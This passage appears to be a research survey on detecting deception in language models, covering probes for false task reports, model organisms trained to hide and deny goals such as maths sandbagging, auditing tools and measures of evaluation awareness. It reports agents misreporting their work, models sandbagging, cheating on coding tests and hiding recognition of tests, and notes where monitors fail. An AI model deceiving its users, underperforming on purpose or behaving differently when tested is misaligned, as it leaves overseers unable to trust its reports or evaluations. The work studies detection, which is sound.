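In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday tasks in simulated shopping, email and payment applications. The 477 task versions put the agent under various kinds of pressure, such as a conflicting order from someone in authority or a file that would not open. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported deleting all the emails it had been asked to delete, although it had deleted none.

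Zhang and colleagues used these judgments to train probes for three kinds of deceptive report: explicit falsehoods, omissions and evasive wording. The probe for explicit falsehoods scored every token of the agent's text and used the highest score as the score for the run. On 332 runs by Gemini models, including 37 with an explicit falsehood, its AUROC was 0.979. But the number of runs it caught depended heavily on the threshold:

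| False-positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

Fourteen of the 37 deceptive runs scored between the first two thresholds, so allowing one more false alarm per 100 turns tripled the number caught. With so few positive runs, another sample could give quite different figures. A combined detector, which also looked for omissions and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% threshold. Its test included only two additional deceptive runs, so the results provide little evidence of how well it detects deception other than explicit falsehoods.

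The false-positive rate is measured per turn and recall per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so a 1% false-positive rate means about 16 false alarms per 100 honest runs. This matters most for agents that rarely deceive. Zhang and colleagues judged 1.7% of the runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to be deceptive, excluding runs they couldn't classify. If the probe worked equally well on that agent, in 1,000 runs it would catch about 3 of 17 deceptive runs at the 1% threshold and raise about 157 false alarms. At the 2% threshold, it would catch about 10 and raise about 315 false alarms. Several alarms might come from the same run, so a person might have fewer runs to check than these figures suggest.

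Zhang and colleagues also took the probe's activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which they ran on the Gemini agents' transcripts. The probe could therefore use only what GLM computed from the text, and had no access to anything Gemini had represented but not written down. In this respect it was a trained text monitor that used GLM's activations to classify transcripts. This method can catch a false report when the transcript shows what really happened, and it works even for agents whose activations outsiders cannot access. But it cannot show whether an agent's own activations contain information missing from its transcript.

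## Hidden goals and beliefs put in by training

An agent that falsely reports success usually leaves evidence in its transcript, but a model that denies a hidden goal may not. Without such evidence, a detector that reads only the text can do no better than guessing, as with the two identical denials about invented citations. Any useful signal must then come from the model's activations or its answers to further questions, so trained goals allow the most direct comparison between probing and asking. The labels are hard to establish, however, because the denial is a lie only if the model believes it has the goal.

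### Showing that a model believes what it denies

Training a model to behave in a certain way doesn't guarantee that it has any belief about the behaviour. Smith and colleagues compare this with deception in animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a reflex, so a lie detector that doesn't flag the model may be working correctly.

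Researchers can also train a model on documents that describe it as having the goal, hoping that it will believe them. Smith and colleagues argue that this doesn't avoid the problem, because checking whether the model believes the documents requires the same tests as checking any other belief. Training the model to hide the belief makes those tests harder, since the model no longer makes the statements that would have revealed it.

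Cooney and colleagues surveyed existing organisms and found that some developers had checked only the behaviour. The survey includes a quotation from the developers of one set of sandbagging models, who thought that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Many older organisms also use Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without special training. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives and training, it falsely admitted to hidden goals four times. On questions about four behaviours it didn't have, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. An admission from a Llama organism is therefore weak evidence that the model knows about its goal.

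Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms to provide clearer cases. They trained each of seven behaviours into both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, then dropped one of the 14 combinations because the model did not lie consistently. For each behaviour, they wrote a system prompt that described it and told the model to deny it when asked. They ran the model with this prompt on about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and then fine-tuned the model on the transcripts with the system prompt removed. One organism, the maths sandbagger, makes plausible mistakes on maths questions in English but answers properly in other languages.

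They also checked whether the training carried over to new situations. On 94% of new maths questions, some disguised as hedge fund interview puzzles, the maths sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming. In the translation tasks and similar tests, the gender organisms acted on their trained belief more consistently than the earlier ones from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One of those earlier models had learned that its user was a woman but assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

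The final test included only lies where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. A chain-of-thought monitor could score 100% on a test of those 60 while catching only 60% of all the lies. The test also doesn't measure how well a probe would do on the other 40. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about labels taken from written reasoning. Researchers who use such labels can't tell whether a detector finds lies in general or only lies that the model has put into words.

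### What happens when training replaces the instruction

Cooney and colleagues asked each organism about its hidden behaviour and about matters it had no reason to lie about. For example, they asked the gender organisms whether they knew the user's age. They used the same detectors as in their tests of instructed lying, and trained the probes and the unrelated-questions classifier afresh for each organism, but still on instructed lies. The medians were:

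| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought monitor did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because of how Cooney and colleagues selected them.

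The two probes ranked trained lies equally well, but the Did-You-Lie probe had the better threshold. This may be because its threshold came from ordinary chats that ended with the same question, "Did you lie?", whereas the reply probe's came from replies on unrelated subjects.

To find out whether training caused the fall, Cooney and colleagues put the gender organism's original instructions in the system prompt of an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B. The reply probe and the unrelated questions still performed at about chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they did poorly on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85. Cooney and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused its poorer performance on the trained version. However, the system prompt also contained an explicit order to deny knowing the user's gender. The probe may have responded to traces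 of that order, as probes for sandbagging did, and those traces would have disappeared when fine-tuning replaced the prompt.

A moderately accurate detector can help auditors decide what to investigate, but a safety case might need a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current lie detector can support high-confidence claims of this kind.

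### A tie between the probe and the model's own answer

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on the seven organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B and an eighth they trained themselves. They asked each organism whether it had its own hidden goal, which it falsely denied, and whether it had the other organisms' goals, which it truthfully denied. They then removed the written reasoning and asked, "Did you respond truthfully?" They had trained the axial probe on each organism's activations as it read the FIBS transcripts, which contained no examples of the hidden goals. For the self-report logit, a reply of "No" counted as admitting the lie.

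| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, logit | Lies caught, probe | Lies caught, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers answers towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only praise | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
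| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Recommends one company to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Median | 0.908 | 0.913 | 40% | 39% |

The last two columns show results when at most 2% of each organism's honest denials raise a false alarm. The medians are almost the same on both measures, though individual organisms differ a lot. The logit was clearly better on the two gender organisms, and the probe caught six times as many lies about praising Anthropic researchers. A detector that used both scores might therefore do better than either alone.

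The tie shows that training the organisms to deny their goals didn't remove the evidence from their answers. An organism can print "Yes, I responded truthfully" after every denial and still give "No" a higher probability after false denials than after true ones. Because the logit depends only on the model's final output scores, the evidence must still be present at the last layer. Reading earlier layers gave no overall advantage, even though the probe was trained on more than 150,000 labelled transcripts and the logit needed no labelled examples to rank the replies.

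The two methods might no longer perform equally well after further training. Training a model to insist that it answered truthfully would directly change the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", while a probe on earlier layers might be less affected. These model organisms can't show whether that would happen.

An activation oracle did slightly better than both, with a median AUROC of 0.94, and detected 43% of the lies at the 2% threshold. The comparison favoured the oracle because it received activations from all 64 layers and every token, while the probe used six layers and only the last exchange.

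### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Cooney and colleagues reported that detectors did badly on trained lies, while Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that probes classified most of them accurately. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different measures. Catching 40% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate gives a balanced accuracy of (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69, not far above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set their threshold on each organism's honest denials, which is easier than using one set on ordinary chat.

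The studies' results still differ when both use AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the axial probe to the denials, with no follow-up question, to make the comparison closer. The axial probe's median AUROC on the seven shared organisms was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Contrast scoring can't explain this gap because Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't use it in this test.

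Probe design explains part of the gap. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same FIBS data had median AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on which of the four deeper layers they used. The axial design scored about 0.09 higher than the best of these. The other 0.11 or so could come from the training data, since the Did-You-Lie probe had learned only from answers about which country a city is in. It could also come from differences in the questions or the models. Cooney and colleagues averaged over organisms built on two Qwen versions, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one. Neither group separated the effects of these differences.

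The written reasoning may matter as well. In the closer comparison, it remained in the text, and every lie in the test came with reasoning that revealed the goal. The Did-You-Lie probe may also have had some reasoning to use, because Cooney and colleagues let the models reason before answering the follow-up question. Averaging the results for each group of organisms shows how the axial probe did with and without the reasoning:

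| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe, reasoning kept | Axial probe, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare, praise, citations and self-promotion | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| User's gender | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Maths | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The last column uses the contrast score. Without the reasoning, the axial probe did better only on the first group. More data and a more flexible probe therefore seem to help with some trained lies, but the evidence doesn't show a general improvement.

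A detector with 40% recall is more useful for raising suspicion than for ruling out a goal. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain goal. If a detector with 40% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags the model's denial, the chance rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.016) = 83%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.784) = 13%. Asking more questions would help, but it would help less if the detector makes the same mistake on every wording.

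### A goal that depends on the customer

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their own model organism to have a hidden goal with some users and not with others, so the same denial could be a lie or the truth. The last line of its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise or free customer. With enterprise customers, the model recommended renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, in 158 of 159 answers about graphics processors. It never did so with free customers. When asked, it told both kinds of customer that it had no such goal.

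With enterprise customers, the probe separated the false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false ones at the 2% threshold. With free customers, the AUROC was 0.745 and the probe caught only 2% of the same false denials. The model had the same weights in both cases, so the probe can't just have recognised a modified model. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free customers "believes" it has no hidden goal.

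If the probe responded only to belief, though, the AUROC with free customers should have been close to 0.5. The higher figure may mean that some trace of the goal remains, or that questions about Bird Labs score higher than the comparison questions whether or not the answers are true. Lie detection also has a practical limit here, because an auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would probably find nothing, even though the same model would give misleading answers to every enterprise customer.

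### The maths sandbagger

Both methods did worst on the model that underperforms at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues think it may not believe it has this goal when the conversation contains no maths. To test this, they gave the model a maths question, left its deliberately wrong answer in the conversation, and then asked about the goal. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Adding an example of the hidden behaviour raised the AUROC for the other seven models too, though by much less in most cases.

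The example may have reminded the model of its goal, but it also put evidence in the transcript. A text monitor could detect a wrong answer to a maths question followed by a denial of underperforming. The improvement may therefore come from making the falsehood partly detectable from the transcript, rather than only from the model's internal state. A text monitor's score on the same conversations would help to separate the two explanations.

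It is also hard to say that the model lacked the belief, because the test included only denials whose reasoning had revealed the goal. That reasoning tended to be worded differently from the other organisms', with statements like "I am trained to underperform" rather than "I underperform". Hollinsworth and colleagues speculate that this wording may have made the probe less accurate. The activation oracle and the self-report logit also did worse on this organism than on any other, which makes a fault specific to the probe less likely. Researchers who attribute a detector's misses to the model not believing it was lying need evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't come from another lie detector.

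### Answers changed by a hint

The tests with an answer key involve a belief that no researcher put into the model. In those tests, the probe and the logit both had near-perfect AUROCs on larger Qwen models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used thresholds set on honest FIBS transcripts, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the larger models' lies, with false-positive rates of at most 7%. The simpler probes caught at most 42% with the reasoning removed. On the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models, the axial probe flagged far too many honest answers.

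These results could occur even if the models didn't remember being influenced. When a model reads "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", it can work out the multiple-choice question again and compare the result with the answer in the transcript. A detector could succeed by using what the model computes after the follow-up question. Such a detector may be good enough for someone who wants to know whether an answer is sincere, but its success is weaker evidence that the activations contained a record of the lie when the model told it.

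### Political falsehoods

Models from Chinese developers provide another natural test, because their training discourages accurate answers on some political subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on 12 such subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, which suggests they had learned the facts.

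Fine-tuning gave stronger evidence. Casademunt and colleagues trained the smaller model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. Over ten attempts per question, the share of known facts it revealed rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples didn't contain these facts, so the model must already have had them. It is less certain that the model represented the correct answer internally each time it gave a false one.

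For lie detection, Casademunt and colleagues compared two ways of asking. In one, they presented the model's answer as another model's and asked it to judge the accuracy. This worked nearly as well as using GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't have the same censorship. In the other, they asked the model whether its own last response contained anything inaccurate or biased. This worked on the 32-billion-parameter model, though with more false positives. The 8-billion-parameter model admitted to inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones. As in the comparison by Hopkins and colleagues, a model judged a transcript better in the third person than in the first.

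Linear probes trained on instructions to be accurate or inaccurate did worse than the third-person question on the larger model and about as well on the smaller one. The probes took less compute than the question, because the models often wrote long responses before giving a verdict.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 90 questions with newer Qwen models and Kimi K3. With a follow-up question and the contrast score, all their probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. The self-report logit had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and 1.00 on Kimi K3, so the probes outperformed it on Qwen, though they had not done so on the hidden goals.

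This advantage is hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers that a judge model rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly true, and left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers came from 2 to 22 of the questions, depending on the model, so a detector could score well partly by recognising which questions tend to get truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also justify the test by assuming that an investigator has only Chinese models, which would not flag these falsehoods when used as text monitors. Casademunt and colleagues found that a censored model could recognise false answers when it thought another model had written them, which casts doubt on that assumption.

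### Searching for an unknown goal

In all of these tests, the researchers knew what to ask about, which an auditor usually doesn't. Suppose an auditor asks a model about 500 possible goals, one question each, and uses a detector that catches 40% of lies with a 2% false-positive rate. The detector would raise about 10 false alarms and would have a 60% chance of missing a real goal on the list. It could not find a goal the auditor hadn't thought of.

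In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well different tools help with this open-ended search. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Half the models learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behaviour. All had further training against confessing, in a weaker or a stronger form. An auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

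The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the model's activations helped on some models but never matched the best text-based tools. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

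Some of these failures came from how the agent used the tools. For a model trained to cheat on impossible coding tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty made matters worse, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. None of the five tools was a trained lie probe, so AuditBench provides little evidence about how much such a probe would help an auditor check a specific suspicion.

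### Training a model to describe its own behaviour

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, approached the same problem by training self-report. They fine-tuned many copies of one model, each with a different known behaviour, then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, to work with all of them. With the adapter attached, each copy had to answer a general question about its unusual habits with a description of its own behaviour. The training minimised

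loss = average of −log P(correct description | question, copy i + adapter).

Shenoy and colleagues used the same adapter for every copy, so it had to make each copy produce the description that matched that copy's weights and couldn't succeed by memorising one description. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones, which reduced made-up answers.

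The adapter used for AuditBench was trained on about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B with other behaviours. The auditing agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that used activations. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, even though they had been trained not to confess.

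The adapter was better at reporting particular habits than the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score replies during training. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 such habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported trying to get high scores from reward models. On nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in code, a summary of the adapter's answers identified the missing refusals at least once for seven of the models, but did not mention the code for any of the nine.

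False positives are a serious weakness. An adapter reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of replies on two models trained to sandbag, and in 15.8% on comparable models that did not sandbag, so a single such reply is weak evidence. Models with no trained behaviour can also describe behaviours from the adapter's training set.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out information the models already have. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. A fixed vector can't contain a different description for each model, so the details must come from the model itself. This is consistent with the tie between the probe and the self-report logit, where the answer probabilities also contained evidence of a hidden goal.

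An adapter still depends on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so its performance isn't comparable with an untrained model's self-report. Cooney and colleagues propose training lie detectors on a similarly varied set of model organisms. Researchers could train a probe and an adapter on the same organisms and labels to find out how much of the adapter's success comes from letting the model describe itself.

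## Recognising a test without saying so

A concealed goal usually lasts from one conversation to the next, but whether a model recognises a test can change with every prompt. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Developers judge a model partly by how it behaves in tests, and if it behaves better when it suspects a test, the results misrepresent how it will behave elsewhere. This problem has already disrupted safety testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research found high levels of openly stated suspicion when it tested early versions of the model, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

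It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about tests in a model's reasoning changed how often the model took covert actions, and another in which similar edits had little or no effect on the answers of open models.

### Three ways to measure recognition

The simplest method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The question changes the input, so a "Yes" doesn't show that the model had noticed anything while it was replying. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) add in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that the question itself may make the model suspect a test. The model could also lie.

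Scanning the model's reasoning for mentions of tests leaves the conversation unchanged, but it detects only what the model writes down. If mentions become rarer, the model may be recognising fewer tests or just mentioning fewer of them. Training can reduce the mentions alone, as it did with reward hacks when Google mistakenly penalised a Gemini model's written reasoning during training.

Probing doesn't depend on what the model's output mentions, but it needs labelled prompts. Researchers usually label each prompt by its source, either a benchmark or a real user, which may not match whether the model recognised a test. A model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and a real user may paste in an exam question or try a jailbreak that looks like a safety test.

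### When two verbal measures disagree

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured both recognition when asked and spontaneous mentions in three Claude models. Anthropic published the results:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
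| Picks the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

When asked, Opus 4.6 recognised tests more than three times as often as Opus 4.5, though it mentioned them without being asked only about a fifth as often. Counting only mentions would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which model recognised tests more often.

The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% probably overstates how much better Opus 4.6 is at telling tests from real use. Whether a model labels a single conversation a test depends on its threshold for doing so. Picking the test from a pair doesn't depend on that threshold, and the share of correct picks, which is comparable to an AUROC, rose only from 0.72 to 0.80. If each model's suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for tests and real conversations, and the false-positive rate didn't change, the improvement on pairs would have raised recognition of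 single tests from 12.5% to about 22%. The rest of the increase would come from a looser threshold. The system card doesn't give the false-positive rates needed to settle this.

Opus 4.6 may also have noticed the tests only once someone asked, so the figures don't prove that it noticed earlier and kept quiet. The institute had only three working days with an early version of the model, but later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version. Anthropic concluded from these results and its own tests that Opus 4.6 is good at recognising tests but "not consistently forthright about this awareness". Apollo's experience with the same model shows that how often it mentions being tested also depends heavily on which tests it is given.

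### Probes that separate benchmarks from chats

Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on six datasets to look for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 70B, an older model. The dataset they chose asked the model whether it knew it was in a test and filled in "Yes" or "No" as the reply. They took the difference between the mean activations for the two replies as the probe's direction. The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.517 for a random direction. The comparison somewhat favoured the trained probe, because the researchers chose its layer from 80 by its score on the same prompts.

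They then applied the probe to four sets of deception tests. It classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like, depending on the set. But it also flagged ordinary requests that resembled benchmark questions, such as finding the elements of a list that don't repeat. The probe may therefore detect the form of a prompt, as *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found for probes of this kind.

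Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters wrote with probes of their activations. They built each probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used it to separate real users' prompts from prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK. The best layer in every model gave an AUROC above 0.7, but several layers fell below chance, especially in the Olmo models.

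The models hardly ever mentioned tests. Each wrote 3,000 replies to MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored how much awareness of being tested each reply expressed, from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0, and at most 0.2% scored 2 or more. The judge's scores were almost unrelated to the probe's, with rank correlations below 0.19 at every layer.

The low correlations might seem to show that the probes detect recognition the models don't express. But mentions were so rare that even a perfect probe would have had a fairly low correlation. If a share p of replies contains a mention, the highest possible rank correlation between a probe's scores and a yes-or-no label for mentions is

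maximum correlation = √(3p(1 − p)).

For the Olmo model with the most mentions, p is 6.1% and the maximum is 0.41. For Nemotron, p is 0.17% and the maximum is 0.07. Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe with random directions, which is more informative. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was below the highest for random directions, so there was little sign that it predicted mentions.

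Steering had a clearer effect. Moving activations towards the evaluation side of the probe raised the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model, so the direction can influence what a model writes. However, the direction came from prompts that mention evaluators, so steering might make a model write about evaluation without making it believe it is being evaluated.

The researchers also tested Olmo at several stages of training. The two kinds of prompt were already partly separable in the base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Separation improved after the first stage of assistant training, and the direction barely changed after that. A base model mostly continues text, which gives it little use for detecting whether it is being tested, so the probe probably detects, in part, the kind of text in the prompt.

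### What the autoencoder found in Opus 4.6

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in words, and its descriptions can mention tests without anyone asking about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's safety tests. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

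To measure this more systematically, the researchers took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript as aware if a grading model judged that any of the 50 showed recognition of a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The rates in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) include 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

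Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise. The researchers also steered the model using a representation of being in a test. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they steered towards the representation and fell when they steered away from it, even when the model never mentioned a test.

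These checks support comparisons between conditions, but they don't show how often the model recognised a test. The measured rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, then with 50 tokens sampled per transcript, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049). The measure can also miss recognition, as it did on the blackmail test, where it found awareness less often than the model openly mentioned being tested. The sampled tokens rarely came from the passage where the model mentioned this, and even descriptions of tokens right beside the mention didn't express awareness.

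The checks are also worse at distinguishing a suspicion of being tested from familiarity with a benchmark. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model can recognise a kind of problem without concluding that someone is judging its behaviour. Rewriting the chemistry question removed both the exam format and any reason for suspicion. Steering is even weaker evidence, because adding a representation of tests to the activations may make the descriptions mention tests whatever the model believes.

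### A model that marks the tests it recognises

None of these studies had labels showing whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tried to create them by training Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it believed it was being tested, without discussing the test or the sign in its reasoning.

The researchers began by training the model on 164,470 invented documents about a company called Guild AI, whose X100 models print the sign when they recognise an evaluation. The model learned to do this too, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The researchers therefore collected replies with the sign that it gave to benchmark questions, and replies without the sign that it gave to real users. A second model removed the talk of tests and signs from the reasoning in these replies.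 The researchers then trained the first model to prefer the edited versions.

In the main tests, a system prompt told the organism that it was an X100 model. Some versions of the prompt added whether it was currently under evaluation. The table gives the share of replies with the sign:

| Prompts | Nothing added | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
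| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

Adding one sentence almost eliminated the sign on MMLU without changing the questions, so the sign doesn't depend on format alone. The training also made the organism much less likely to describe the prompt as test-like in its reasoning, but it still did so in 93 of the 714 replies with the sign that GPT-5.6 Terra judged.

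When nobody tells the organism whether it is in a test, the sign mostly follows the form of the question. The researchers compared its replies with the original Qwen's reasoning on the same prompts. The organism printed the sign on 72.4% of the prompts that Qwen had described as test-like, and on 16.5% of the others. But it printed the sign on only 10.6% of the prompts where Qwen had suspected that the *user* wanted to test it, compared with 23.7% of the rest. The training may have encouraged this, because all the examples with the sign came from benchmarks and all those without it came from real users.

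In simulated office scenarios where it could blackmail someone, the model organism printed the sign in only 0.4% of replies even when the system prompt stated that it was being evaluated. These scenarios differ a lot from its training data, so the missing sign doesn't show that it failed to recognise them as tests.

### Testing detectors against the marker

The researchers used the sign to test linear probes, an activation oracle and the *Jacobian Lens*, a method by Gurnee and colleagues. The Jacobian Lens is similar to the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step directly to an earlier layer. That ignores what the layers in between would do to the activation. The Jacobian Lens approximates their effect with a matrix, J. Each entry gives the average change in one entry of the final activation for a small change in one entry of the earlier activation. If raising an entry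 by 0.01 raises a final entry by 0.03 on average, the matching entry of J is 3. For an activation h, the lens calculates

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where norm rescales the vector, W contains the model's word-scoring weights and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The best version compared the probability of words such as "benchmark" and "graded" with that of words such as "customer" and "production".

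All the detectors were based on the original Qwen, so none had learned what the sign meant. The researchers tested ten probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens and 18 versions of the oracle's question at 11 positions in the text, always before the sign appeared. Each method did best just before the organism began to reason. These were the AUROCs for predicting whether the sign would appear:

| Prompts | Best probe | Best Jacobian Lens | Best oracle |
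|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain harmful requests with added hints of a test. On Triggers, none of the three methods was clearly better than chance.

Even these medians are too favourable, because the researchers picked the best version of each method by its results on these prompts. They also tested 12 neutral directions at the same position, choosing the layers in the same way. The 95th percentile of those directions' scores was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661, so picking the best of ten probes could produce a score of this size by luck. The oracle's 0.632 was also only slightly better than the 0.580 that the same model reached without oracle training, again using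 the best version.

The BIG-Bench Hard results add little, because the prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without this benchmark, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle. The WildChat results are more encouraging. All the prompts come from real users, so a detector can't succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt belongs to. It could still succeed by recognising prompts that look like exam questions, and a classifier that reads only the prompt might do as well.

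One of the weaker probes used the same 16 prompt pairs as Heidari and colleagues. In their six models, probes built from these pairs separated benchmark prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Here, the corresponding probe predicted the sign with a median AUROC of 0.485. The models differ, but the contrast shows why a probe that separates two datasets may be no use for identifying which prompts a model has recognised.

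The same direction worked much better for steering than for detection. On HarmBench, steering the organism towards evaluation raised the share of replies with the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering it towards deployment lowered the share to 0.2%. Ghosh found the reverse for truth probes, which predicted answers well but had little influence on them. How strongly a direction changes behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects a property.

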